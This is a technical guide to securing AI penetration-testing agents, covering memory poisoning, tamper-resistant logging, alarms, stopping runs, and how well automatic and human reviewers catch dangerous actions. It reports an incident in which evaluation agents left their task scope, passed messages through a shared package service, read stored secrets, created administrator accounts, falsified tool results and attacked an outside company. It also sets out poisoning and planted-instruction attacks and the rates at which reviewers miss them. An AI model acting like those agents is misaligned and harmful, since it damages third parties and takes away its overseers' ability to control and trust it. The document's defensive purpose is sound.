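*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), an analysis of automated penetration testing, distinguishes short-term memory, which a system discards after a task, from long-term memory, which carries experience into later tasks. A system that deletes everything at the end of a test loses only the long-term memory, since it would discard the short-term memory anyway.

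Short-term memory can be valuable by itself. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) reports that a memory component raised PentestGPT v2's score on a set of web challenges from 77 to 85. The component also helped the agent keep track of passwords it had found and so take over a fourth machine in a simulated network.

However, when Lovelace and colleagues gave both versions of PentestGPT extra notes that started empty in each trial, outcomes didn't improve. In the older version, the notes nearly tripled the model's reasoning time per step. The newer version never repeated forgotten work on these short exercises, so it didn't have the problem the notes were meant to fix.

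The best evidence that long-term memory helps comes from *Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Google and Michigan State University built a system that finds and exploits flaws in software whose source code it can read. It saves patterns, strategies and working commands from earlier tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, removing this memory lowered the success rate from 59.1% to 50.0% on one set of exploitation tasks, from 60.0% to 40.0% on another and from 31.5% to 22.6% on a third.

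He and colleagues also tried a fixed memory that experts had prepared and the agent couldn't change. It helped at first, but performance soon levelled off, while agents that kept adding to their memory kept improving. An operator who permits only a fixed library therefore gives up some learning. But nobody tried to poison the memory in this experiment, so the results show the benefit of an open memory and not the risk.

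### Choosing what to keep between tests

Keeping no memory between clients gives the strongest protection, and Pasquini and colleagues recommend sharing as little as possible. Keeping no memory also protects confidentiality. An agent that saves "key findings" from a configuration file may save the passwords in it, and a harmless question in a later session can then reveal them.

Many clients order a second test after fixing the flaws, and it helps the agent to know what it found in the first. Keeping a separate store for each engagement preserves this knowledge without exposing other clients' data. Each store should have its own key, since in RedAmon a single key opened every user's history. Separate stores also stop agents in one test from leaving messages for agents in another, as OpenAI's agents did on a shared package service. They don't protect the second test from poisoned data that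 came from the same client's server during the first.

Recording the origin of each memory helps with this problem. If a server turns out to be hostile, the operator can delete everything that came from it, including summaries based partly on its output. The orchestrator has to record the origin itself, because a manipulated model could misstate it. PentestGPT's newer version already requires every saved observation to be an exact excerpt from tool output. This prevents the model from inventing evidence, though a hostile target can still put false statements in the output. Recording origins sacrifices little useful learning, but the weak overall result for source weighting in Gao and colleagues' comparison suggests that it gives limited protection by itself.

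Expiry limits how long an undetected poisoned memory can affect the agent. Operators have to delete old memories because they don't reliably lose influence over time. Wang and colleagues ran four unrelated Claude Code sessions between storing the rule and testing it. Among cases where the agent had stored the rule, the attack's success rate fell only from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The end of the follow-up test is a natural expiry date for an engagement's memory, because deleting it earlier would make the agent repeat work and keeping it longer adds risk with little benefit.

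### Approving skills but not every memory

New skills are rare, so a person can take the time to review each one. The reviewer can read the whole skill and try it on a practice machine. The approval should apply only to that exact version, so any later change requires another review. The skill store must enforce this rule itself. In RedAmon, an attacker could add a skill without going through the model, so an approval step in the agent's workflow would have missed it.

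Agents write memories far more often. If an agent saves 300 notes during a test and a person spends 30 seconds on each, the review takes two and a half hours. People who approve hundreds of similar requests also tend to stop reading them carefully. Even a careful reviewer may miss a note that is harmful only when combined with others. Pasquini and colleagues know of no automated check that can reliably replace human judgement in this review, and consider soft persistence an unsolved problem.

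An operator can avoid most of these decisions by letting the agent write freely to a store that only the current engagement uses. At the end of the test, the agent proposes a few general lessons, such as a scanner setting that works better on slow networks. A person checks them, removes client details and adds the useful ones to a read-only library for future tests. The agent learns more slowly than it would with open memory, but the reviewer checks perhaps five lessons instead of 300 notes.

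## Monitoring, human approval and stopping a run

Pasquini and colleagues warn that an attack launched from a hijacked worker may leave traces only in that worker's raw system logs. An attacker with administrator rights on the worker can edit those logs, so the operator needs records from outside the worker and someone with the authority to act on them.

### What to record and where to keep it

Most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). The paper recommends append-only storage, which accepts new records but no changes to old ones. For a penetration test, the operator could collect these records:

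| Record | What it contains | Where to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Model decisions | Instructions, the model's output, the plans it rejected | Orchestrator |
| Tool calls | The exact command, its output, and the rule or person that approved it | Orchestrator |
| Processes | Each program that starts in the worker, and what started it | Host, or a sensor inside a microVM |
| Network flows | Destination, port, amount of data, and whether the proxy allowed the connection | Egress proxy |
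| Credential use | The credential's label, the destination and the test it belongs to | Credential broker |

The list includes rejected plans because *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends recording them, along with how retrieved information influenced the agent's decisions. Recording that influence can help an investigator find the web page that misled an agent.

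The records should share identifiers. A sample record in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) links the session, the plan, the tool call and the permission that allowed it. An investigator can then find every call that used a particular permission after the plan changed.

Each event should be recorded on a separate machine as soon as it happens. The worker should have no access to that machine, and the orchestrator should be able to add records but not change them. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (2026) treats this as necessary for detecting a compromised orchestrator, which could otherwise delete the evidence.

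A hash chain lets the operator detect later changes to a log. Each record includes a checksum, or hash, of its own contents and the previous record's hash, so changing an old record breaks every link after it. An attacker who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute the chain, so the operator should regularly copy the latest hash to another system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends both measures and reports that NIST has called for logs that agents can't tamper with.

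The monitoring system's keys also need protection. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including sensor credentials for its monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

Logs can also expose the client, because tool output contains passwords and customer data. *Clawed and Dangerous* suggests storing hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the contents. An investigator can use a hash to check that a saved copy is unaltered, but not to recover what a hostile server sent. For penetration tests, it seems better to keep the full output, encrypt it with a separate key for each engagement and delete it on a date agreed with the client.

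### Why the agent's transcript is not enough

A transcript records the commands the model requested and the output that came back. An attacker's code in the worker can act without a request from the model, so the transcript doesn't record what it does. The code can also change the output of commands the model did request. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool results in about 7% of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI incident, though only in small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read, which is hard to reconcile with that finding.

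Comparing independent records can expose the difference. Suppose the transcript shows a scan of the online shop, while the proxy's log shows hundreds of blocked connections to a hospital. No tool call explains those connections, so something else in the worker must have made them. The process records may show which program did.

The choice of sandbox affects how easily the operator can collect process records. A sensor on the host can record each program that starts in a container. A microVM has its own kernel, so the host can't observe the programs inside it and the sensor has to run there instead. An attacker with administrator rights can switch that sensor off, but can't take back records already sent out of the microVM. An alert should also trigger if the sensor suddenly stops reporting.

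### Alarms during an authorised attack

Security monitoring normally looks for port scans, exploit attempts and repeated failed sign-ins. A penetration test consists largely of these, so the usual alarms go off all day and staff get used to dismissing them. Similarly, the client's security team can't tell the test from a real intrusion unless the operator supplies the test's source addresses and hours.

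Alarms based on the scope are easier to interpret. An operator could watch for:

- repeated attempts to reach an address outside the scope
- traffic from the worker that no tool call explains
- a credential used in the wrong test or sent to an unrelated system
- any contact with the orchestrator's internal interfaces
- use of a decoy credential that no task requires

OpenAI is adding decoys, which it calls "deception-based tripwires", to its research environment. In a penetration test, decoys belong on the operator's own systems. The agent is supposed to collect credentials from the target, so a decoy there would set off an alarm when the agent was doing its job.

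False alarms will still happen. An ordinary page on the shop's website may load a picture from another company, and the proxy will block that connection. Logging is enough for a single block like this, but a series of different attempts to reach the same outside system should alert a person.

### How OpenAI missed its early warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they attacked Hugging Face. This is how the incident looked to its staff:

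| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert about a port sweep, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The package service failed, and an investigation found signs of a break-in at administrator level | They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
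| 7 July | Repairs were in place | They resumed cyber evaluations |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown party | They asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC about unusual identity-related requests | They began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials turned up in files the agents had stored elsewhere | They told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation completely |

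The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why they let the run continue. A port sweep may have seemed normal for a cyber evaluation, but the agents' task of exploiting assigned software gave them no reason to sweep the research network.

On 19 July, responders took 5 hours and 34 minutes to reach the runs themselves. During that time, the agents read the 956 secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. Responders deleted the account about eight hours after it was created.

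OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should" instead of "could".

OpenAI already had monitors that check models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. The company estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after the incident, when it knew what to look for and had used that knowledge to improve its monitoring. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had stopped the run, which did not happen on 27 June.

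### From an alert to a stopped run

For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, so up to an hour could pass before a pause. The company is also working on automatic termination when nobody responds.

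Pausing a penetration test usually only causes delay, so the gateway can cut the worker's connections as soon as a serious alarm goes off, and a person can decide afterwards whether to restore them. The operator should name that person and a deputy for every hour of the run. Both need the authority to stop the test without asking whoever is waiting for the results.

The response could then follow this order:

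1. Cut the network at the gateway, including open connections, privileged workers and routes through shared services.
2. Pause the worker without deleting it.
3. Revoke every credential that the worker held or could use.
4. Copy the worker's memory and disk, and lock the external logs.
5. Inform the target's owner and anyone else the worker may have affected.

An attacker's program doesn't take instructions from the model, so asking the agent to stop can't replace the first step. Cutting the network isn't enough by itself either, because someone who has stolen credentials can still use them from another computer, and a program the agent left on the target can keep running there. The target's owner needs to know where to find that program.

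Revocation has to cover the keys that issue credentials as well as the accounts that use them. On 19 July, agents in one run found a signing key that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used it to make themselves administrators again. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, but this would not have kept out anyone who still had a working signing key.

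The fourth step conflicts with the rule of deleting the worker after every test. After an alarm, preserving the worker should take priority over deleting it, because investigators can't examine a deleted worker to see what ran in it. Preserved files also helped OpenAI identify its victim, because they contained Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.

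The operator can use the proxy's log to identify which outsiders to contact. A short warning with the times, addresses and accounts involved is more useful than a complete explanation weeks later. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials on the day it found them, but Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier. If the agent has found a previously unknown flaw in someone's software, the developer needs to know as well. OpenAI told JFrog about the first Artifactory flaw on 6 July, a day after opening its investigation.

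Restarting a stopped run needs a separate decision, and it should not be approved until someone can explain every signal that led to the stop and show that the repaired boundary holds. OpenAI restarted in July after fixing the flaw that its staff had found, but the repairs soon failed. The company now has clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

### How well automatic reviewers work

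Stopping a run after an alarm is too late to prevent some actions, such as deleting a database. An automatic reviewer, usually a second model, can check an action before it happens.

After the incident, OpenAI tested two of its product safeguards. Its production software and instructions cut attacks outside the task more than a hundredfold. An automatic reviewer, which checks tool calls that need extra permissions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company tested.

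Both results come from OpenAI's own preliminary experiments. The company doesn't give the number of runs or the reviewer's false-alarm rate. It also attributes the hundredfold drop to ChatGPT's software in one passage of its report and to Codex's in another. The results are encouraging for ordinary coding work, but a penetration-testing agent needs permission to attack, so the same instructions might have less effect or prevent useful work.

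Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer in this coding agent sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or any tool output. A hostile page therefore can't pass instructions directly to the reviewer, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision. But the reviewer also can't tell where a detail came from. In a penetration test, it couldn't distinguish an address supplied by the client from one supplied by a hostile server, so it would need the scope as a separate input.

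Anthropic's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports a larger test. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, published on besthub.dev, describes a test by outside researchers with much less favourable results.

| Test of Claude Code's reviewer | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
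| Artificial attempts to steal data | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not tested |
| Dangerous commands from a study with paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks, outside test | 81% of 142 | 20% of 111 |

The first miss rate is uncertain because it rests on 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The outside test used vague requests, such as cleaning up or cancelling things without saying which ones. Some risky actions also never reached the reviewer, because Claude Code allows certain edits automatically. The reviewer still missed 70% of the risky actions that did reach it.

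Anthropic's explanation of its own misses makes the poor result less surprising. In most of them, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Penetration testing often raises this question of consent because the client has agreed to some attacks and not others. A clearer scope leaves the reviewer less to guess.

Another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, allows a limited comparison with OpenAI's reviewer. Planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.0% of attempts without the reviewer and 5.8% with it. None succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's reviewer on, but only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without it, so there were few successful attacks for the reviewer to prevent. OpenAI has since updated its product.

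The number of attempts an agent gets after a block matters as much as the reviewer's miss rate. Suppose a reviewer catches 89% of dangerous actions and each attempt is independent. If the run stops at the first block, a dangerous action gets through 11% of the time. If the agent may try three times, the chance rises to 30%, and with ten tries it reaches 69%. Claude Code stops after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, then asks a person, or ends the session if nobody is available. An operator running penetration tests should probably set a lower limit for the most serious actions.

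### How often people approve dangerous actions

People do not necessarily make better reviewers. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

In the study with paid testers, one permission prompt partway through a coding session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer's catch rate did not change with session length.

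Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had little to lose, so an experienced penetration tester responsible for a client's systems might be more careful. Participants in another study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), did better but still approved 40% to 67% of the overreaching actions they were prompted about. The highest rate came from people who had written their own permission rules beforehand, but this comparison was exploratory, and these people were prompted only about actions their rules had left open.

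Human approval can fail because reviewers are fatigued or because prompts give them too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A prompt to run a program from the target's server has the same weakness, because the command doesn't show what the program contains.

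Refusing an agent's request may not be enough to enforce a limit. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, after which the agent continued in another way and the person couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. The orchestrator should therefore turn a refusal into a rule that it enforces for the rest of the run.

### Which actions need a person

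An operator should save people's attention for rare decisions in which they know something the software doesn't. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simple order: software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. For the online shop's test, this could mean:

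| Proposed action | Decision |
|---|---|
| Scan or read pages within the scope | Allow |
| Contact a system outside the scope | Block |
| Run an unfamiliar program in the worker | Allow and record |
| Try a discovered password on another system | Ask the operator |
| Change customer data or risk an outage | Ask the operator, who may need the shop's consent |
| Move a script to the operator's computer | Ask the operator, after quarantine |

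The third row requires no approval because neither a person nor a model can reliably judge such a program, and the reference layout already treats the worker as expendable. Asking would use up attention without adding much safety. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some coding agents that similarly allow operations inside the sandbox and ask only when one would cross its boundary. A penetration test also needs the fifth row, because its most damaging actions can stay entirely within the permitted network.

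Rapid7's testers currently approve every live test. The company plans to let low-risk, read-only actions run automatically, while people keep approving actions that change a system. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, despite its reviewer's better score.

A good approval prompt states the action's target, its likely effect and whether the action is reversible. The orchestrator should take these facts from its own records, since a manipulated model might describe a harmful action as routine. If nobody answers in time, the orchestrator should treat the request as refused.

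An operator can approve a plan instead of some of the individual requests. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests they read plans more carefully, though they may have rejected many plans for reasons other than safety. An operator could approve a move from scanning to exploiting the checkout page and still require separate approval before the agent changes an order.

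### Testing the boundaries continuously

OpenAI's report warns that a secure environment can develop gaps through mistakes or a combination of seemingly unrelated changes. The connectivity test done before each run therefore also needs repeating during long runs and after any change to the network, the proxy's rules or the worker's image.

Each repeat can test the alarm as well as the barrier. When the gateway blocks the forbidden connection, the monitoring system should report it, and the alert should reach the person on duty. The operator should also run the whole stopping procedure from time to time and measure how long the last connection takes to close, because an untested stop button may fail to stop the privileged workers or a shared service.

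Such probes only cover routes that somebody has thought of. OpenAI wants to make its models' search for unknown weaknesses continuous, but it hasn't published results. An operator can do something similar by telling an agent to break out of a copy of the environment that contains no client data or working credentials. Because the agent may succeed, it needs at least as much containment and supervision as one in a real test.

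If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. That estimate applies only to the model and configuration tested, so the operator should repeat the attempts before giving a stronger model the same worker.
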